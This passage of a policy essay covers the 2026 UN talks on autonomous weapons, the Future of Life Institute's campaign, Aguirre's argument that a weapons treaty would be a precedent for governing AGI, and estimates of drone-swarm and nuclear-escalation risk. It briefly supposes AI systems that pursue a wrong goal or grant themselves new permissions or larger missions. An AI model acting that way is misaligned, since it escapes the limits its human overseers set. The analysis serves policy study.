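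The next day, American and Russian diplomats weakened the text, according to a Washington Post article of 26 September based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026) summarised the article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The diplomats removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. They did this in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and the smaller delegations could not keep up. One of the Post's sources compared the process to death by a thousand paper cuts. *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of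 the same article, reports that the changes took about 15 hours.

Other evidence supports this account. Two diplomats told Reuters on 4 September that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Washington had also formally asked at least six governments to support its position, which one diplomat saw as a sign that the Americans wanted an agreement. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegation told the same meeting that the group had simply run out of time on some subjects.

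The group adopted the report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. An AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dated the agreement to Saturday, probably because the chair had proposed that delegates "stop the clock" and carry on into the evening.

For anyone worried about misalignment, the most important loss was the clause limiting a system's ability to modify its mission parameters, which neither summary of the Post's article mentions. Negotiators probably dropped it in the last few hours before the adoption. Türkiye was still explaining its interpretation of the paragraph hours beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript, because it wanted to be sure that a weapon could still navigate and protect itself within limits that a person had authorised. A week later, France listed the limits on modifying mission parameters among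 the elements missing from the report. The deactivation clause may have survived, since Brazil, Cuba, France and Mexico did not name it when they listed what was missing.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | Still functional, and tied to what a system "is capable of" |
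| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition missing or diluted, according to Brazil |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain | Dropped by 3 September |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Significant changes only with human intervention | Absent, according to France |
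| Reviews of modified weapons | States should carry them out | Left for further discussion, according to France and the United States |
| Ethics | "Due regard" in the chain of command | Absent, according to Cuba and Panama |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word used, though users must be able to anticipate effects | In the draft of 3 September, then deleted |

Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version had referred to reliability and predictability. The December draft did not, so the chair must have added or restored the words in 2026. The deleted requirement for human review of targets is also more specific than anything in the December draft, which only called for a person to assess the legal obligations. The deletions on the last day therefore removed some safeguards that had been in the text for less than a year.

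The new wording on human control may matter less. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Italy added that they may do so "directly or indirectly", which could allow a commander to set limits beforehand and then let the weapon select targets.

The definition survived largely intact. The chair stated for the record that it depends on capability, and that the group had considered and rejected versions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Britain, which had objected to capability as a test in 2024, joined the consensus. The final wording provides separately for a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the attackers themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A weapon that selects its own targets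 from a class, such as any tank in the area, still counts as autonomous.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report from the talks did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties had to decide in November whether to start those negotiations. Talks on a mandate for a binding treaty collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. The parties instead adopted a mandate for 2027 and 2028 under which the GGE is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and, as JURIST reported, recommend whether it should be binding.

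Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The United States was more flexible about the process. It expected the work to take several years and require more sessions and specialist subgroups, and it wanted states to exchange information on their practices voluntarily. In November it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

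European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the campaign for a binding treaty and wanted states to negotiate it within one year. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of legal and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but put more weight on finding a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain stressed preserving the consensus. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject, took a similar middle position. It wanted a mandate bold enough for real progress but balanced enough to attract broad support.

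The number of states in favour depends on what counts as support. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, a weaker commitment than the title implies.

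The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots complained that it would delay a ban on weapons that target people. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules* (2026), a report in The News International.

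### What blocked a treaty

The consensus rule was the immediate obstacle. By August, 66 of the 128 parties, slightly more than half, had declared themselves ready, so a simple majority vote would probably have opened negotiations. The rule has also held back work unrelated to AI. According to the Guardian's report, the parties have adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although they agreed a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions.

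But the rule only gives a veto to states that already want to use one. Without it, states would probably have produced a treaty that the main military powers refused to join. Those powers did much the same outside the CCW, at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, where China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving the subject to another forum.

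Opponents said they objected because IHL already covers these weapons, a view Le Poidevin attributes to the United States, Russia, India and Türkiye. This is partly a sincere legal position. Türkiye, for example, has not joined the 1977 protocol that added many of the modern rules on protecting civilians, and it did not want the GGE's wording to bind it to rules it had not accepted. It insisted that each "must" in the report referred only to obligations a state already had.

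The legal argument does not explain all the deletions. A state that believes existing law is sufficient should have little trouble restating it, yet Brazil complained that the final report omitted a prohibition that Brazil considers part of existing IHL. A commitment to reliable weapons does not conflict with IHL, but it would give critics a standard for judging particular weapons and could later become a treaty obligation. States building autonomous weapons have an interest in avoiding both. This motive is an inference, since the Russian mission did not comment to Reuters and the American mission did not immediately reply.

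Confusion between autonomous weapons and more advanced AI slowed the talks in earlier years. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records that a delegation at one session proposed defining autonomous weapons partly by their capacity for "self-determination". A Washington Post article, reprinted as Stars and Stripes' *Future of warfare could be a lot more grisly than Ukraine* (2022), described delegates as "flummoxed by the unknowable dimensions of intelligent fighting machines". It also attributed the slow pace to deliberate delay by military powers such as Russia.

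By 2025 the main disputes were still about the definition and human control, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025). But they were now about which real weapons to include. Le Poidevin reported that diplomats were still arguing about the word "lethality" on the last day. In their statements the following week, neither supporters of a treaty, such as Austria and Brazil, nor opponents, such as Russia and the United States, mentioned misalignment or superintelligence. States then agreed on a definition but not on negotiations. If confusion over terms had been the main obstacle, progress on the definition should have made more difference in November.

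### Whether a technology-neutral definition helped

The American delegation told the preparatory meeting that a definition had "long eluded" the group, partly because the technology kept changing and states feared including too much or too little. Describing a function meant negotiators did not have to decide what counts as AI or predict what it could do in ten years. A state also cannot escape the definition by calling a rule-following weapon "automated", as Britain once did.

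The group's working conditions changed as well as the definition. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a single evolving text, and the result was not binding. States might have accepted a different definition under those conditions, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing on one that required a theory of machine intelligence.

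Critics can reply that a neutral definition hides an important difference between weapons. A munition that matches radar signals works the same way on every flight unless someone alters it or a part fails. A classifier can change with each retraining, and a weapon that learns during a mission can change between targets. Colijn and Podar's case for regulating the algorithm itself rests on differences like these.

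But a neutral definition does not prevent special rules for learning systems. The December draft defined weapons by function and restricted real-time machine learning in a separate clause. The safeguards for learning systems were lost in September because negotiators removed that clause and the reviews of modified weapons. The definition remained functional throughout. The deletions matter most for ordinary failures. Suppose an army retrains its drone's classifier every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage, and one update makes it worse at recognising ambulances. A required review of significant modifications could catch the mistake before anyone launched the drone. The rule would not have to mention deceptive alignment, a term that would have given sceptical governments another reason to call the rules premature.

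The GGE can return to these clauses in 2027. France has asked for expert discussions on mission parameters and modified systems, and the United States has named the review of modifications as a subject that needs more time.

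## The Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began work in 2014, campaigns against both autonomous weapons and the race to build AI that people may be unable to control. It asks for different rules on each, but it has also argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would set a precedent and prepare governments to manage general AI. The Geneva talks have not produced a treaty, and there is little sign that the people who govern general AI have used the work done there.

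### The 2015 open letter

On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an AI conference, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its definition of autonomous weapons is close to the functional one that states provisionally accepted ten years later. It covers an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria, but not a cruise missile, because a person chooses the missile's target.

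The signatories mainly feared an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and common and eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They also worried that AI weapons would turn the public against AI in general. The letter does not mention machines that pursue goals of their own.

*Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay that campaigners published in Scientific American in August 2015, reported about 1,500 signatures on the day of release and more than 17,000 a week later. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. Most of the later signatories were not specialists. By January 2016, Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers in AI and robotics and more than 17,000 other people.

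The parties to the CCW had held two expert meetings on autonomous weapons before the letter appeared. The letter may have encouraged them to set up the GGE the following year, but they might well have done so anyway. It gave the campaign the support of people who understood the technology. FLI probably found many of them through its work on general AI, including a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico that January.

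### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had the idea for a film after meeting a senior American defence official. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the official had assured him autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films. The official was addressing loss of control, but Russell had been worried that a few people could use autonomous weapons to kill a great many, because weapons that need no pilot can be launched by the thousand.

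FLI paid for the film *Slaughterbots* and released it on 13 November 2017, when the GGE was holding its first talks. In the film, which lasts just under eight minutes, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies at the person's head and sets off an explosive charge. Terrorists then get hold of the drones and commit mass killings. The drones do what their users want throughout, so the film is about misuse rather than misalignment.

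Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons, thought the film worked well as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He made the case in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article that his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also posted. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

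- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these questionable at best. After the other side published a point-by-point reply, he wrote in CNAS (2018) that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how governments and societies will respond. He later told FLI that the film's drones were "very doable with existing technology", but he expected countermeasures and controls on proliferation to prevent the outcome it showed. He also credited the film with being specific enough that viewers could at least tell what Russell was worried about.

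Russell had already addressed some of these points in his interview. He knew of no defence that would work against a very large swarm. He compared a ban to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has largely stopped mass production even though recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find. Chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders, and drone makers could do the same. A terrorist could still build a few dozen drones, but might as well pilot them by hand. Only attacks with thousands of drones require autonomy, and a treaty could keep drones from being sold in those quantities.

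Later evidence gives each side some support. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre himself noted that several non-state groups had just launched mass drone attacks. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that nearly all the technology for such a weapon now exists, which is consistent with Russell's view. But he also reports that people still pilot most small drones in Ukraine, and that most countries have little reason to build weapons that kill indiscriminately. This fits Scharre's doubts about the first assumption, at least for now.

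The film reached more than two million viewers within weeks, but it is hard to name a government that changed its position because of it. In 2017 the GGE agreed only to keep talking. Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and the CCW's present mandate runs past the end of that period. FLI made a sequel, *if human: kill()*, before another Geneva meeting, according to *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

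### Two campaigns in one organisation

FLI now runs a database of autonomous weapons, a guide for diplomats and a monthly newsletter. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls on states to ban weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. This is close to the ICRC's position. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations at a September 2026 forum in New York, sponsored by FLI, the ICRC, six governments and others. When the November conference did not open negotiations, FLI published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration: We must take the issue elsewhere* (2026).

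FLI's work on general AI is directed mostly at companies and lawmakers. In 2023 it published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it organised an appeal against pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds all human intellectual abilities. In an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said companies should not pursue this goal without a regulatory framework.

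FLI therefore uses the same budget and staff for both risks but proposes separate rules for each. Its weapons campaign could win a treaty that does not cover superintelligence, and its appeal on superintelligence does not depend on the weapons talks in Geneva. The precedent argument is the main link between the two efforts.

### Aguirre's precedent argument

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, set out the argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Many of them, he suspected, considered autonomous weapons unimportant. He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work in general. The argument runs as follows:

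1. **The two problems are alike.** Both involve races between rivals, secrecy, difficult questions of responsibility, and systems that people may be unable to predict or control. Governments and armies are certain to be involved in weapons and may be involved in AGI.
2. **Races make people careless.** A country or company that thinks coming second would be a disaster will neglect safety. It loses if it stays out of the race, but it can also lose if the race makes everybody less safe.
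3. **Avoiding a race takes practice.** Rival powers would have to cooperate on AGI and bring their militaries along. The institutions for this are unlikely to appear quickly. The OECD, standards bodies and the EU could develop some of them, but such bodies tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier. They therefore avoid the issues that would matter most in a dangerous race.
4. **Weapons are the easiest place to start.** Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, the public dislikes them, and few companies make money from the kinds a treaty might ban.
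5. **An agreement would carry over.** States would have drawn one line between decisions that machines may take and decisions that people must keep, and they would have learned how to negotiate another.

Aguirre's evidence for the fourth step was reasonable but partisan. He cited a survey in which 61% of people opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned it. He acknowledged this and added that the public probably understood little about the subject.

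He also drew a technical parallel, arguing that early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. An early weapon might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a much better one could find and kill every member of an ethnic group. Similarly, a weak AI system makes mistakes, while a very capable one could pursue the wrong goal effectively.

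This parallel works well for the early versions. The dangers diverge once the systems become competent, because a competent misaligned system, unlike a competent weapon, is not carrying out somebody's order. Banning the sale of such weapons could prevent the massacre, but it would do nothing about a model that has learned the wrong goal.

Another of Aguirre's examples, about illegal orders, comes closer to misalignment. If an autonomous weapon always obeys its commander, the army loses the protection that a soldier's refusal can provide, but giving the weapon the ability to refuse means building one that sometimes disobeys people. Designers of general AI face a similar choice. Aguirre also notes that an army wants its weapons to be predictable to its own side but not to the enemy, and he expects this conflict to get worse as the AI improves.

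### Which weapons the argument covers

Aguirre complains that people conflate very different weapons. He sets aside cyberweapons and software that only advises a human, and sorts the rest by what they attack.

| Class | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal anti-personnel | A small drone that kills people who fit a profile | States should ban these first, because they are easy to abuse and give major powers little advantage |
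| Non-lethal anti-personnel | A robot that subdues people without serious injury | A general ban is probably unwise, though authoritarian governments could misuse them |
| Force-on-force | A munition that attacks crewed vehicles or military buildings | Less worrying, with limits for states to negotiate |
| Anti-machine | A ship's automatic missile defence | Generally acceptable, though a very good defence against nuclear missiles could upset deterrence |

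One reader asked why a weapon built to attack military vehicles would be any less likely to hit civilian ones. Aguirre replied that it could be used against civilian vehicles, but that armies mostly fire anti-tank weapons at tanks. This is plausible for a well-equipped army in open country, but less convincing if the weapon's software cannot reliably tell an army lorry from a delivery van.

FLI's public material does not always distinguish between the classes. *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2021) treats "slaughterbots" and "autonomous weapons systems" as synonyms and defines them as AI weapons that kill human targets. This definition excludes a munition that attacks only radars, which is an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition. The name "slaughterbots" is good for publicity, but it describes only the first row of Aguirre's table. Jones also warns that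 "killer robots" and similar terms remind people of the Terminator and make the weapons sound far off. This is a problem for FLI because its campaign uses such terms.

### Objections from readers

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who had already written sceptical posts about the campaign. The commenter argued that the world needs to learn how to develop AGI safely, and that a ban would waste a chance to practise because armies learn nothing about safe development from a weapon they are forbidden to build. Aguirre replied that a ban would give states practice in deciding together which decisions to delegate to machines, and then in enforcing the result. They could still gain technical experience from defensive and non-lethal systems, since hardly anyone wants to ban those.

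The strength of this objection depends on what one wants to do about general AI. A ban on a class of weapons is a poor precedent for a regulator who intends to allow powerful models after testing them. But by 2025 FLI was campaigning against the pursuit of superintelligence, which made a weapons ban a much closer precedent for its aims than it had been when Aguirre wrote.

The same commenter doubted that anyone had learned much that would help with AGI from the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on landmines, which bans one simple kind of autonomous weapon. Aguirre thought this was the wrong comparison and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention. He said the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, but did not say what. Russell's interview suggests one cautionary lesson. He considered the convention's lack of verification and of required industry cooperation a big weakness,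 and thought industry's part in the chemical treaty had been very important to its success. An agreement on general AI would need verification, because rivals would want proof that nobody was cheating, and industry cooperation, because companies build the models.

The commenter also thought that it would be easier to reach international agreement on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity than on autonomous weapons, because defence companies could come to support the weapons and governments would become less willing to give them up as they proved useful in battle. Aguirre answered that few people care enough about internet connectivity to demand a treaty on it. An agreement that is easy because little is at stake shows little about whether rivals can cooperate when their armies have something to lose.

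Both have a point, but the prediction that autonomous weapons would be useful in battle has held up well. Choussat writes that jamming in Ukraine has pushed drone makers towards more autonomy, because a drone that makes its own decisions does not need a radio link. Britain cited the war as one reason for refusing even to define autonomous weapons. Aguirre wrote in 2020 that such weapons lacked strong interest groups. By 2026, opposition to the campaign came mainly from governments that wanted to avoid committing themselves.

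Another reader pointed out that rivals can fail to cooperate even when they all know they would be better off cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Aguirre accepted that he had put this part unclearly. A precedent showing that cooperation is desirable would therefore not be enough, because states would also need a way to make each other's promises credible.

Aguirre made his most important concession to a reader who thought that AGI might well come from scientific or commercial work. He agreed that if private companies developed it and governments stayed in the background, work on weapons would be less relevant as a precedent and bodies such as the OECD would matter more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Private companies now build the leading general-purpose models, although governments could still take a larger role later.

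### What Geneva has built, and who has used it

Scharre offered a more modest version of the argument when FLI put it to him on its *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020). He said the stakes of autonomous weapons were "certainly not existential" unless somebody connected autonomy to nuclear launch decisions. But for people worried about advanced AI, he said, an agreement between states on some limits would be useful even if the particular rules mattered little, because it would create "institutional muscle memory". The people and relationships behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, came from earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

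That example is a better answer to the doubt about landmines than Aguirre's own. Experience did carry over, because the same people moved from one weapons campaign to another. But the two campaigns involved similar diplomats, legal arguments and meeting rooms, and moving to general AI is a bigger change.

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners in Geneva have gained experience by working through several versions of one text. Before the November conference, Travers (2026) described that text in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* as a possible basis for a future instrument. Drafters of rules on general AI could copy the method of defining a system by what it does, but not the definition itself, because most general-purpose models do not engage targets.

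Some of the abandoned clauses might be more useful. A rule like the one on changes to a weapon's mission could stop a software agent from giving itself new permissions or a larger task. But the December 2025 draft left testing and reviews to each state, so negotiators gained little practice in checking whether a rival complies. Such checks would make promises credible in any agreement on general AI, and they may be the hardest part of it.

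There is no clear case of anyone using this experience to govern general AI. The EU's Code of Practice grew out of EU legislation, and AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, so these rules came from regulators and industry, much as Aguirre said they might, rather than from arms control. Choussat's article suggests that the GGE's work in Geneva is not well known even among researchers who study both subjects. He wrote in July 2026 that international organisations such as the UN had not yet addressed the definition of autonomy, although the GGE had provisionally agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon seven months earlier.

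FLI has carried a way of campaigning from one cause to the other. It used an open letter with famous signatories against autonomous weapons in 2015 and against the training of larger models in 2023. The clearest practical benefit so far went to the weapons campaign, when researchers interested in the future of AI lent it their names. Aguirre had predicted a benefit in the opposite direction.

The precedent argument is about what would happen after an agreement, and states have not reached one, so none of this refutes it. But the delay is a problem for Aguirre's fourth step. If autonomous weapons are the easiest case for military powers, the outcome in Geneva is a bad sign for any treaty on AGI. If his critic was right that they are a hard case, the outcome is weaker evidence about AGI, but there was also less reason to start with weapons as a rehearsal. FLI would still have other reasons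 for wanting a ban, including the danger of mass killing that the film was about.

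## How funders and researchers ranked the two risks

Aguirre based his case for a weapons treaty on precedent and on an estimate of how many people autonomous weapons might kill, both directly and by making nuclear war more likely. Researchers who looked at scenarios like his mostly concluded that drone swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, and that AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons is more dangerous. Funders have put far more money into AI safety than into autonomous weapons, but it is hard to find a grant that depended on whether the funder saw them as one risk category or two.

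### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually rank causes by three criteria. Scale is the good that solving a problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already attracts, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would buy. Multiplying the three gives a rough value for an extra dollar:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage solved when resources grow by 1%) × (percentage by which a dollar increases resources)

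The last factor explains why these funders look for neglected problems. An extra $1 million doubles a field's annual budget if that budget is $1 million, but raises a $350 million budget by only about 0.3%.

Scoring "dangerous AI" as one cause can distort a foundation's estimates of scale, neglectedness and tractability. For scale, the foundation would probably use human extinction, which is the worst outcome of misalignment but a far-fetched result of a loitering munition. For neglectedness, it would add up all the spending and conclude that the cause is well funded, even if nearly all of the money goes to AI safety. For tractability, it would have to average the prospects of a treaty that a single state can block with those of a safety test that a company could adopt next month. Weapons would look more important and less neglected than they are, so the foundation could give them too much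 or too little funding.

The method usually measures scale in lives, so it gives no weight to the objection that no machine should choose whom to kill.

### The price of a mass drone attack

Aguirre wanted governments to regard small drones that hunt people as weapons of mass destruction. He defined these as weapons that let one person kill many others with very little support, such as an army. His estimate of the cost has four steps:

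1. A mass-produced drone with an explosive charge costs about $100.
2. Half of the drones succeed, so each death costs $200.
3. Delivering them doubles the cost, to $400 a death.
4. Killing 100,000 people therefore costs $40 million.

He thought the drones for such an attack might fit in one 40-foot shipping container. For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a country must first spend billions developing it.

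The cost per death is the price of a drone, doubled to cover delivery and divided by the success rate, so errors in these inputs multiply. If a drone costs $1,000 and only 5% succeed, each death costs $40,000 and the whole attack costs $4 billion.

The commenter who had doubted the precedent argument thought the inputs were much too favourable to the attacker. Drones that cost $100 fly only about 100 metres, and consumer models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, drones from a single container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The noise of the first explosions would warn others, most people are indoors or in a vehicle at any given time, and the drones would soon run out of power. Cities could also install launchers that shoot drones down. The commenter thought no terrorist group could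 manage an industrial project as big as an order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines.

Aguirre called this analysis speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would improve slowly while defenders protected every public place, and that such protection would be very expensive. He also agreed that terrorists were not the main worry, saying that small states were more likely to make or buy such weapons, though the weapons might later reach other groups.

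Most of the commenter's points are reasons an attack would be less likely to succeed or more expensive, but they don't rule one out. A cost of $4 billion would deter a terrorist group much more than a government. The argument about industrial scale applies more strongly to terrorists for the same reason.

In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, written four years after the organisation first studied the subject, its head of research Matt Lerner reports that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, which he considers close to Aguirre's figure. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 million. This suggests that Aguirre was roughly right about cheap hardware, but it does not show that anyone could launch 200,000 drones together. People still pilot most small drones in Ukraine, as Choussat noted, and a pilot can fly only a few at once.

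Lerner also cites two forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The first, on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate somebody by 2025, resolved as "no". The second gives a 75% chance that "slaughterbots" will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035, a threshold far below 100,000 deaths.

### Soldiers' lives and the risk of nuclear war

Aguirre's second calculation is about escalation. He feared that opposing autonomous weapons would react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) adds that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. But it also saves soldiers' lives, so Aguirre asked which effect is larger.

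He compared two versions of one war. In the first, *N* soldiers die, and there is a probability *p* that the war leads to a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. In the second, machines replace the soldiers, so none of them die, but the probability of a nuclear exchange rises to *q*. Using machines changes the expected number of deaths by:

(*q* − *p*) × *M* − *N*

The machines cause more deaths than they prevent if the rise in probability is greater than *N* divided by *M*. Aguirre put *M* at one to seven billion and *N* at tens of thousands at most. With 50,000 soldiers and four billion nuclear deaths, any rise above one in 80,000 meets this condition.

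Aguirre's post gave the formula as (*q* − *p*) × (*M* − *N*), and a reader pointed out the mistake. Under this formula, any increase in the nuclear risk, however small, outweighs the soldiers' lives. Under the corrected one, the increase must exceed a threshold to outweigh them, so its size matters.

For the world as a whole, Aguirre used estimates that the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%. He then supposed that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. If *r* stands for this relative rise and *S* for the lives that automation saves, the formula becomes:

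*r* × *p* × *M* − *S*

With *r* at 10%, the first part comes to between 500,000 and about 150 million expected deaths.

The commenter estimated *S* at about 650,000 lives over thirty years. This assumed that automation would prevent a quarter of the deaths in conflicts involving states, which were killing about 87,000 people a year. The commenter also thought that multiplying the two lowest inputs, or the two highest, gave implausible extremes, and preferred average values of 10% for *p* and four billion for *M*. The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice.

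| Inputs | Chance of nuclear war (*p*) | Deaths if it happens (*M*) | Expected deaths from a 10% relative rise | Relative rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| Average | 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| Highest | 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

With the lowest inputs, automation saves slightly more lives than a 10% rise in the chance of nuclear war would take. With the other inputs, autonomous weapons do far more harm than good. The baseline chance of nuclear war varies by a factor of 40 and the death toll by a factor of seven, while the number of soldiers saved matters only at the low end.

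The most important input is *r*. Aguirre's value of 10% is an assumption, and even the sign of *r* is uncertain. The commenter argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if the first losses are machines, which would make *r* negative and reverse the conclusion. They also asked how governments could see these weapons as safe to use if they made dangerous escalation more likely. A government may correctly expect few casualties among its own troops and still misjudge how its enemy will respond, but this shows only that a positive *r* is possible. The commenter conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation now seemed much more important than some of the direct effects, and that a 10% rise would outweigh the lives saved, but considered 10% too pessimistic.

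Another reader raised a danger that neither calculation includes. Autonomous weapons could help autocratic governments stay in power without popular support, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that lasted indefinitely would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. The reader added that this might be a stronger reason to work on surveillance or global governance than on weapons.

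### Drone swarms and nuclear command

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, writing at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, assessed both dangers in their 2022 chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people, across several regions, within minutes to several years. They judged drone swarms unlikely to cause one in the near future.

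At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain that many drones. In 2019 the defence information company Jane's expected the world's armed forces to buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones but only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Consumers, by contrast, bought about five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected annual sales to reach 9.6 million by 2030. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on this scale might become feasible if all commercial supply chains switched to weapons.

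The military half of that comparison is out of date. Small attack drones are now used regularly in the war in Ukraine, so a forecast of 2,000 attack drones in ten years is a poor guide to how many factories can make. Production was probably the weakest of the chapter's reasons. An attacker would still have to move the drones to several regions undetected and coordinate them there. A state would also need a reason to prefer them to the weapons it already has.

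On that last point, Maas and colleagues compared Aguirre's $40 million attack with the cost of nuclear weapons:

| Weapon | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| American B61 nuclear bomb | $4.9 million, without the aircraft |
| Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads | $48.5 million |
| North Korean nuclear warhead | $18 million to $53 million |
| Aguirre's drone attack | $40 million |

A Minuteman therefore costs only a little more than the drones, and any one of its warheads could kill 100,000 people. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The comparison favours nuclear weapons because it leaves out the billions a country spends developing them. A government without a nuclear programme might find drones easier to obtain, since they need no uranium or plutonium.

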